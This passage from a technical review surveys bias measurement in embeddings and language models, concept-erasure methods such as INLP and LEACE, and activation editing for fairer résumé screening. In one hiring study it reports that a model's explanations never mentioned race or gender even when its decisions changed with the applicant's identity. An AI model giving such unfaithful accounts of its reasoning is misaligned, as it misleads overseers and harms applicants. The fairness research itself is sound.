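Even positive results were inconsistent. The test for mathematics and the arts should behave much like the one for science and the arts, and the lists are the same length. With sentences, BERT had a p-value of 0.00001 for mathematics but 0.14 for science, while GPT had 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. Three versions of the test for race and pleasantness, with different lists of names and attributes, gave ELMo p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The lists evidently didn't represent a single concept in these models, so a result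 for one list of names is weak evidence about other names.

May and colleagues suggest that the sentence templates may be less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. Timkey and van Schijndel supported the second explanation in 2021 by finding that a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in such models.

Sentences made it possible to test for biases that no single word expresses. One example is the double bind, in which people see women as less likeable if they clearly succeed in a male-dominated job, and as less competent if their success is uncertain. The test sentences included "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills." After correction for the number of tests, the only significant results came from control versions that didn't mention engineering. Those results linked women with incompetence in general, which is a bias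 but not a double bind.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to remove bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT found no significant bias in a debiased BERT on four of six test sets, and concludes that the test is not an effective measure for BERT. Successful debiasing would also produce insignificant results, so an insignificant SEAT result could mean either that the model has no bias or that the test failed to detect it.

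Association tests work better in some other models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models, which match images with captions. They replaced the old attribute lists with words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, and the variance of the effect sizes in the text-only tests fell by about a third. Cosine similarity is also a more natural measure here, because CLIP's training directly raises the cosine between an image and its caption. The choice of training data predicted bias best, and datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias. The "downstream performance" in the title is accuracy at tasks such as classifying images, so the study doesn't show whether the bias leads to unfair decisions.

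### Asking the model for associations

Outsiders can't run WEAT or SEAT on a closed model, but they can ask it to associate words. Bai and colleagues introduced the LLM Word Association Test in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), with a journal version in 2025. The model is given two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a mixed list of words about careers and family, and has to write one of the names next to each word.

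*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

score = share of career words paired with Ben + share of family words paired with Julia − 1

If the model pairs 7 of 8 career words with Ben and 6 of 8 family words with Julia, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A model that follows the stereotype every time scores 1, and one that writes "Ben" next to every word scores 0.

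Most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested produced stereotyped pairings, although they showed little bias when asked directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same contrast in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B. None showed bias when asked explicitly, but most tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

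These scores measure outputs rather than vectors, and a model may produce a pairing because the two words have similar activations, because the prompt has the format of a psychological test, or because training rewarded certain answers. The forced choice can also exaggerate a preference. If a model gives "Julia" only a slightly higher probability than "Ben" next to every family word, and always writes the more probable name, it pairs all of those words with Julia. The score can also depend on how the model answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports less bias in some cases when models reason before answering.

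*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) used freer associations and compared models with people. In an existing dataset, people had given the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cue words, with 100 repetitions per cue. A matching dataset contained responses from Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku to the same cues. The researchers turned each dataset into a network, linking two words more strongly the more often one was a response to the other.

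To measure associations between words, the researchers gave one word some "activation" (unrelated to the activations inside a language model) and let it spread. At each step, half of a word's activation stays and the rest spreads to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If "woman" starts with 1 and its only links are to "mother", with strength 30, and "strong", with strength 20, they receive 0.3 and 0.2. After many steps, the researchers compared how much activation from paired words such as "woman" and "man" had reached stereotypically female adjectives, such as "gentle", and stereotypically male ones, such as "forceful".

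All four networks contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. The word "muslim" had more negative associations in the human network but more positive ones in all three models, which Abramski and colleagues suggest may come from training that overcorrected. "African" had negative associations in all four networks. The human network had almost no bias about sexual orientation, while all three models had some. The choice of words matters here, because one of the four was "straight", and many of its associations have nothing to do with sexuality.

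### Do the scores predict decisions?

A bias score is more useful if it predicts unfair decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores do. They trained hundreds of models across several tasks and languages, starting from word vectors with varying amounts of bias, and compared the vectors' WEAT scores with differences in how well the models worked for different groups. Positive correlations appeared "only in very restricted settings", and many correlations were zero or negative. They advised against using WEAT to measure bias in models but still considered it useful for studying bias in human texts.

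Part of the problem was that WEAT and the tasks measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists taken from the words in the tasks' own test data. The correlation rose to moderate or high for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) but stayed close to zero for hate speech detection. A system deciding whether "she" is the doctor or the nurse can use the link between gender and occupation directly, whereas detecting hate speech depends on much else. Even in coreference resolution, F1 still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences when the vectors had a WEAT score of 0.

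Using the same data for both measurements can also inflate the correlation between them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both were measured on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in behaviour.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026, revised from a September 2025 study) tested what happens when bias is reduced, which correlations can't show, by retraining three open-weight models. It again measured bias from outputs, as the difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The retraining made the two answers about equally likely and penalised changes to the model's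 behaviour on neutral prompts.

They then used the models to predict facts about people from descriptions that could include the person's sex. In one set-up, they froze the model and trained a logistic regression on its vectors. The table shows the gap in answer probabilities before and after retraining, then the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions for two datasets, one about employment and the other about whether a person earns more than $50,000.

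| Model | Gap in answers | Employment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.084 → 0.071 | 0.302 → 0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.071 → 0.054 | 0.303 → 0.301 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.063 | 0.303 → 0.302 |

The gap shrank by 85 to 93 percent in answers, 15 to 24 percent in employment predictions, and 1 percent or less in income predictions. The small change for income makes sense, because the logistic regression learns from data in which men more often have high incomes, and balancing the model's associations doesn't change those data. When the researchers also added copies of the training examples with the sex reversed, the difference in employment predictions fell to between 0.014 and 0.016.

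In the other set-up, they trained the models themselves to make the predictions, and included a third dataset on credit. The differences in positive predictions and in error rates each shrank in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset (p = 0.019 for each). The difference in accuracy shrank in seven, which was not significant (p = 0.089). For Llama on the credit data, the difference in positive predictions more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118. The p-values are based only on the direction of each change, and the nine combinations share three datasets, so the evidence is weaker than nine independent trials would provide.

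*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found almost no connection between the status a model associates with a surname and how it scores candidates with that surname. The study tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the upper class. To measure association, Abdullah X gave each model a surname and required it to divide 100 points among schools or universities of different status. To measure decisions, Abdullah X had the models score fictional candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing the surname but keeping the qualifications the same.

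Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to upper-class surnames than to common ones. All eight gave them more than other rare surnames, so the names' rarity doesn't explain the result. But the surnames hardly affected the decisions, as these four models show:

| Model | Extra high-status points for upper-class surnames | Effect on candidate's score, in standard deviations |
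|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |

For five models, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Across all eight, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.201 (p = 0.633).

### Why the answers differ

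With only eight models, a correlation of 0.201 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini and Claude had very strong associations but gave upper-class candidates no measurable advantage, so a strong association is not enough to bias a decision. But because no model showed much bias in its decisions, the study can't show whether the associations would matter in a task where surnames did affect the outcome.

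Arzaghi and colleagues also asked a different question, because they compared each model with itself before and after retraining. A correlation across models shows whether those with stronger associations make more biased decisions, but many other differences between the models can hide the connection. A before-and-after comparison can therefore reveal a small benefit even if association scores are useless for ranking models. However, retraining adjusts all the model's weights, so the fairer predictions may not come from the weaker associations.

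How much a decision leaves to the model's judgement probably matters too. In most of the surname tests, the model had four relevant facts about the candidate and a rule for weighing them, which left little room for a stereotype to affect the decision. Abdullah X also tested a version without explicit weights and again found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests, but the prompt still included the candidates' qualifications.

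Bai and colleagues found that their word association scores predicted biased decisions better than embedding-based scores did. They measured this by putting the association task and the decision in a single prompt. A model that has just paired Julia with "home" and Ben with "office" may choose roles for them that fit its earlier answer, so the result may overstate how closely associations and decisions are linked in ordinary use.

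Their decision tasks also required the model to choose between people from different groups, and GPT-4 was less biased when it didn't have to compare them. In the surname study, the models scored each version of a candidate separately. A small preference can decide every close choice between two people while barely changing either one's score, so a model that passes a test of individual scores may still be biased when it ranks applicants.

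## Removing gender or race from a representation

One remedy for harmful associations in a model's vectors is concept erasure, which changes the vectors so that a protected attribute such as gender or race cannot be read from them, while preserving as much of the other information as possible. Any claim that an attribute is unreadable needs to specify the type of classifier, because a more flexible classifier may still detect gender where a linear one cannot.

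### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which have 300 numbers per word. They scaled every vector to length 1 and kept 26,377 common words and phrases. They then subtracted one vector from the other in ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. The differences weren't parallel, partly because words have other uses, as in "man the station". They therefore took the first principal component of the differences, which explained most of their variance, as the gender direction g.

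"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" projected the names of occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. The projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with US crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. GloVe vectors trained on different text put the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern did not depend on one training text.

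A program then searched for pairs of words whose difference pointed in the same direction as she–he. Ten workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers judging a pair found it appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen–king, and stereotyped in 29, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. As in other analogy tests, the two words in a pair had to be different, so the program could not give "doctor" for both sexes.

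### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender from "nurse" but not from "queen". They picked 218 gendered words by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the three million entries in the full vocabulary. They treated every other word as neutral and removed its component along the gender direction:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

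They then scaled the result back to length 1. This is the neutralise step.

The equalise step changes gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It averages the two vectors and removes the average's gender component, which leaves a shared part ν. The two words then become

ν + √(1 − ν · ν) g and ν − √(1 − ν · ν) g

"Grandmother" and "grandfather" now differ only along the gender direction g, by equal amounts in opposite directions. A neutral word such as "babysit" has no component along g, so it is equally close to both words. The step also erases some useful differences between them, such as the fact that only "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

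After both steps, workers judged 6 percent of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19 percent. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on two word similarity tests and one analogy test changed by less than half a point.

The researchers also noticed that bias could link two neutral words, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67 percent of its similarity to "softball". Debiasing moved "receptionist" out of the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball-football axis. They had no objective standard for how much of such a similarity was bias, so they could only give examples.

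They looked at race briefly and left it for future work. On a line from "whites" to "minorities", occupations such as "lawyer" and "legislator" were at one end, and occupations such as "butler" and "footballer" were at the other.

### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that removing the gender direction mostly hides the bias. Three made-up vectors show how this can happen. Let g be (1, 0, 0), with positive values towards the male end:

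| Word | Before | After removing g |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |

None of the words has a gender component any more. But "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "receptionist", down from 0.87, and its similarity with "captain" is 0. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" had a female association can guess that "nurse" had one too. The other two coordinates reflect all other aspects of how people use the words, and many of those aspects tend to be similar for words with the same stereotype.

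Gonen and Goldberg tested this on the published debiased vectors. They took the 500 supposedly neutral words with the strongest male association in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female association, then used a program to sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original association for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 strongly gendered words. It correctly classified 88.9 percent of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3 percent before debiasing.

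A second debiasing method, which trains GloVe to collect gender information in one coordinate so that users can delete it, did no better overall. Its clusters matched for 85.6 percent of the words, and the classifier labeled 96.5 percent correctly.

These results show that the original association is recoverable, but not that everything that remains is bias. The words with the strongest gender associations included "bra" and "breastfeeding" for women and "rookie" and "training camp" for men. Useful vectors have to keep clothing and motherhood apart from sport, and a program that separates those topics will also separate most of these words by gender. Gonen and Goldberg's practical concern still holds, because a classifier that never sees an explicitly gendered word can learn to favour men through words with male associations.

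Removing more directions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed one or more principal components of the gender pairs from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Removing the first component brought neutral words' projections onto the gender direction close to zero, which is almost guaranteed by definition. Association test scores changed more slowly than the projections did and sometimes rose again, while the words' nearest neighbours changed more with each removal.

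### Iterative nullspace projection

Hand-picked word pairs may miss directions that nobody would think of. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find them instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Remove each vector's component along the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives every vector the same score.
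3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

Suppose words with a male association average (1, 1) and those with a female one average (−1, −1), but the second number varies so much within each group that the classifier uses only the first. Setting the first number to zero leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second classifier can still tell apart. Another round sets the second number to zero, which removes that difference but also erases everything else in these two dimensions.

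After 35 rounds of removing learned directions from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could distinguish male from female associations with only 49.3 percent accuracy, down from 100 percent. Removing learned directions worked much better than removing directions chosen using word pairs. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten word-pair directions lowered it only to 80.7 percent. The gendered words also no longer formed two clusters. However, a small neural network still recovered the association with 85.0 percent accuracy, and professions still tended to have neighbours that shared their original association.

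Many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the two groups' averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, though INLP did better on association tests. In the example above, that direction is (1, 1). Removing it moves both averages to (0, 0) and keeps all the variation along (1, −1).

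### LEACE and equal averages

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if every group has the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower loss than one that ignores the vectors and always makes the same prediction. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better.

The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average vector, so if the groups have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average in all of them. Because the usual training losses are convex, replacing each score with that average never increases the expected loss. A constant score therefore does at least as well as any linear score. If the average vectors differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to do better than a constant.

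Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the one that changes the vectors least:

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average and W is the whitening transformation from the section on distance. P projects onto the difference between the whitened group averages, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening.

For example, let the group averages be (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and let the two numbers be uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Ordinary projection removes the component along (1, 1), which turns the vector (2, 0) into (1, −1). LEACE also moves vectors along (1, 1), but it subtracts (1, 1) multiplied by

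0.2 × first number + 0.8 × second number

so (2, 0) becomes (1.6, −0.4). Both methods move the group averages to (0, 0). The average squared change is 2.5 with ordinary projection and 1.6 with LEACE, which gives less weight to the number that varies a lot for other reasons.

For two groups, LEACE removes a single direction. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. LEACE changes the representations so little that it can also be applied at every layer of a model in turn. In LLaMA-7B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions had no effect, so the model evidently relies on the information that LEACE removed.

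Both methods have been important in research on fairness, where a common test uses short online biographies from 28 professions. A classifier predicts the profession, and researchers compare how often it recognises women and men who really have that profession. If it identifies 80 percent of female nurses and 60 percent of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.20. The table gives the root mean square of the gaps over all professions:

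| Method and vectors | Accuracy (%) | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, FastText word vectors | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3 → 77.3 | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, profession classifier refitted | 79.3 → 78.1 | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The last row shows that most of the original gap returned when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, although linear classifiers still could not predict gender across the whole dataset. The average vectors for men and women can be equal over the whole dataset and still differ among nurses or among surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this, so in each round of INLP they trained the gender classifier on a single profession. That may be why INLP's gap stayed small even with a retrained profession classifier, though INLP also removed far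 more of the vector.

### Protecting against nonlinear classifiers

A nonlinear classifier can still separate two groups whose averages are equal. Suppose each vector is a single number, which is 0 for every woman and either 1 or −1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0, so no linear score helps. But squaring the number separates the groups perfectly, giving 0 for women and 1 for men. Neural networks can easily compute such functions.

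One response is to add features such as the square and then erase linearly in the larger space. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out that this protects only against linear classifiers in that space, so a classifier that combines the same features nonlinearly may still succeed. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to reduce a measure called HSIC, which adds up the covariances between many smooth functions of the vector and of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no classifier can do better than guessing.

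In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combined this measure with an autoencoder. An encoder turns the original vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the person's gender label. Training minimises

loss = (length of x − rebuilt x)² + λ × HSIC(z, gender)

The decoder gets the gender from the label, so z doesn't have to contain it. The first term rewards keeping everything else in z. The method needs gender labels for training but no information about the later task.

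On the biographies, Simai and colleagues trained new classifiers on the erased vectors to predict gender and profession, and compared the results with Obliviator's at similar levels of erasure:

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy with Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56 | about 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | about 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
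| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63 | about 81 | 66–74 |

Guessing gender gives about 56 percent accuracy, so the erasure was nearly complete for BERT but not for Llama. Earlier studies predicted profession from unchanged BERT vectors with 79 to 81 percent accuracy, so the erasure probably lowered that accuracy by roughly five to seven points, although the classifiers were not identical.

The researchers also erased race from representations of tweets, using race labels inferred from dialect rather than reported by the writers. When they predicted the tweets' sentiment, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and two measures of fairness than competing methods did. The results in the table measure only whether gender can be read from the representations, not how much fairer the profession predictions became.

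Simai and colleagues prove that the method erases perfectly if the decoder rebuilds every vector exactly and z is independent of the attribute. Training on a finite dataset can't guarantee either. LEACE's developers conjectured in 2023 that protecting vectors against every nonlinear classifier requires either damaging them or knowing in detail how the data arose. The 2026 results are much better than what was possible then, but they don't refute the conjecture because they come from tests with particular classifiers.

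### Erasure without labels

All of these methods require the gender or race of the people in the training data, which companies often don't have or may not collect. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. For example, a profile that mentions a university in Nebraska reveals something about its author's country, even without a country label.

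H-SAL turns each profile into a vector with a language model. It then removes the 50 directions in the main text's vectors that vary most closely with the profile vectors. An older method, SAL, does the same with attribute labels instead of profiles.

They tested both on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where a classifier had to predict whether readers had found an answer helpful. The gap is again the difference in how well the classifier recognises true cases across groups, here in percentage points and averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

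| Attribute and site | Original gap | Gap with labels (SAL) | Gap with profiles (H-SAL) | Accuracy with profiles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 → 65.1 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 → 57.1 |
| Reputation on the site, Stack Overflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 → 54.3 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8 → 58.1 |

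Profiles worked at least as well as labels for country and reputation on these sites. Removing 50 random directions barely changed the gaps, so deleting arbitrary information does not explain the improvement. But H-SAL usually removed many more directions than SAL, which may explain part of its advantage.

Half of the answers were helpful by the study's definition, so guessing scores 50 percent. On the Mathematics site, the classifier's score fell from 61.0 to 57.1 percent, losing more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

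The method achieved little for gender, and on Stack Overflow it widened a gap that had been negligible. The researchers inferred gender by matching users' display names against a list of baby names from England and Wales, which makes the labels unreliable. They did not test race. The method can work only where people write about themselves in ways that reflect the attribute, and checking the result still requires attribute labels for at least some of those people.

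### When the task needs the same information

Erasure assumes that an attribute can be separated from the information a task needs. In the biographies it can't be separated completely, because some professions consist mostly of women and others mostly of men. *MANCE* (July 2026), a method that restricts edits to directions in which the data normally vary, shows how much this matters. When it could degrade the information it was meant to preserve by at most one percentage point, its strongest version reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of 13 models, compared with 12 when the limit was five points.

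Ravfogel and colleagues varied the strength of such a link in tweets labelled by sentiment and by the race that the dialect suggested. When both groups were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy on sentiment from 76 to 75 percent and the gap between the groups from 0.19 to 0.16. When one group wrote 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had come from dialect rather than sentiment, since a program that looked only at dialect would have been right 80 percent of the time. But the classifier was also less accurate than it had been on the balanced tweets, so erasure probably removed information about sentiment too.

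He, Li and colleagues proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) that part of this conflict is unavoidable. For example, a group might have equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, with women making up 80 percent of the nurses and 20 percent of the surgeons. A score of 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon treats women and men in the same profession identically. But women average 0.8 and men 0.2, because a larger share of the women are nurses. Requiring equal averages for women and men would rule this score out.

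To make the averages equal and still separate the professions, one can subtract 0.3 from every woman's score and add 0.3 to every man's:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surgeons | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Women and men now have the same average score across the whole group, but the scores of a woman and a man in the same profession differ by 0.6. The score also separates female nurses from male surgeons, the two largest groups, less well than before, with a gap of 0.4 instead of 1.

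He and colleagues show that this holds in general for tasks and attributes with two values each. If the two are associated, vectors with equal averages for both attribute values either lose all linear information about the task or still reveal the attribute within at least one of the task's classes. A better eraser can't avoid this, because it follows from making the averages equal. A version of the problem remains even with a perfect nonlinear eraser.

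Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each class instead of over the whole population. In the example, it would give female and male nurses the same average representation, and do the same for surgeons, while keeping the difference between the professions. Researchers need labels for both the task and the attribute to fit it, but not to apply it.

The tests of TC-LEACE used images rather than text. One dataset contained 19,237 chest X-rays, in which the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A check on all patients together missed this, because it found less information about the tubes than the diagnosis alone would reveal. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that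 linear classifiers had lost on the diagnosis, without revealing much more about the tubes within each diagnosis than LEACE did.

Like LEACE, TC-LEACE gives no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers or on new data. It also leaves some information about the attribute in the vectors by design. In the example with nurses and surgeons, anyone who can tell from the vectors that a person is a nurse can still guess that the person is a woman and be right 80 percent of the time.

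## Does editing representations make hiring decisions fairer?

Researchers usually judge an erasure method by whether a classifier can still predict gender or race from the vectors. An employer who screens applicants with a language model wants to know instead whether the model would make the same decision if the applicant had a different name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this second test to compare editing a model's activations with telling the model not to discriminate.

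### Interview rates for matched résumés

Researchers made versions of 111 real résumés from information technology workers, using names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. They asked the model whether to interview each applicant. Since the versions of each résumé were otherwise identical, a consistent difference in interview rates must come from the name or the pronouns.

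Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the second was a long warning against favouring any group, including historically disadvantaged ones. The third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity. The instructions seemed to work in this simple set-up. The gap between Black and White applicants, averaged over the four instructions, was 2 percentage points or less in every model.

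The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's page, Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 12 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, and the difference was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also favored women over men, usually by a smaller margin. They favored the same groups with text from General Motors and Palantir, and when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page.

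Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap in the commercial models to between 0 and 4 points. The gap rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also said that only the top 10 percent of applicants should get an interview. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity. One résumé described a long career in military IT. Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the applicant was "Tamika Williams", but rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

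In another test, the only clue to an applicant's race was a line about membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same two cities and have mostly White students. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each selected applicants from Howard and Morehouse for interviews at a rate about 8 percentage points higher. The colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so this gap may not be due to race.

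### Shifting each activation to the midpoint

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used is called affine concept editing. It gets its directions from a separate set of short, invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring or lending, in versions that differ in the person's race or gender. For each layer and each attribute, it works as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each of the two groups, such as Black and White.
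2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Project both group averages onto u and take the midpoint of the two projections, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the two groups have average projections of 4 and 2. The edit changes every activation's projection to the midpoint, 3, so one that starts at 4.5 moves by 1.5. Plain removal would instead set every projection to 0, where neither group's activations normally lie. In early trials, this worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 but damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

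Unlike LEACE, the edit does not prevent a linear classifier from predicting race, because step 2 changes the direction of the difference between the group averages. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the scaled difference is (1, 2). Removing everything along (1, 2) leaves a difference of (0.8, −0.4) between the averages, which a linear classifier could use. The edit can still succeed if the hiring decision doesn't depend on this remaining difference.

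### What the edit changed

The table below gives the average interview rates across the four instructions, before and after the edit, when the prompt included Meta's description. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | White applicants interviewed (%) | Black applicants interviewed (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 → 33.2 | 45.5 → 32.7 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
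| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5 → 79.5 | 80.7 → 79.1 | 75.7 → 75.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2 → 86.5 | 85.1 → 86.9 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3 → 66.9 | 58.6 → 67.1 | 73.2 → 69.5 |

Across all the tests, the average gaps after the edit were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. This is a large improvement on prompting, although the averages make the edit look slightly better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, after the edit, Mistral favoured White applicants by 3.2 points with one instruction and Black applicants by 1.8 with another. The largest remaining gap for a single instruction was 5.4 points, between women and men in Gemma 3 12B. The samples are also small. Each rate for a single instruction is based on about 222 decisions, so a gap of 1 point amounts to about two interviews.

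The table also shows that models can reach equal rates in different ways. Mistral's gap closed because the model interviewed fewer Black applicants, while Gemma 3 12B interviewed many more applicants of both races. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing a 10-point gap doesn't require raising the White rate by 19 points. A company with a fixed number of interview slots would have to make the edited model stricter, then check that the gap had not come back.

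The edit also removed most of the gap in the college test, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 points in the opposite direction in Mistral and Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges, since the race direction came from texts unrelated to these colleges. But the evidence is indirect, because if a model associates race with prestige, its race direction will contain some of both.

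### Why an earlier edit transferred badly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a similar idea a few months earlier. They asked two small models to decide on invented applicants for university places and jobs. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian names over Black and Latino ones, the opposite of the bias Karvonen and Marks found. Its bias score in hiring more than doubled when a sentence told it not to discriminate, and more emphatic versions of the instruction led it to reject everyone.

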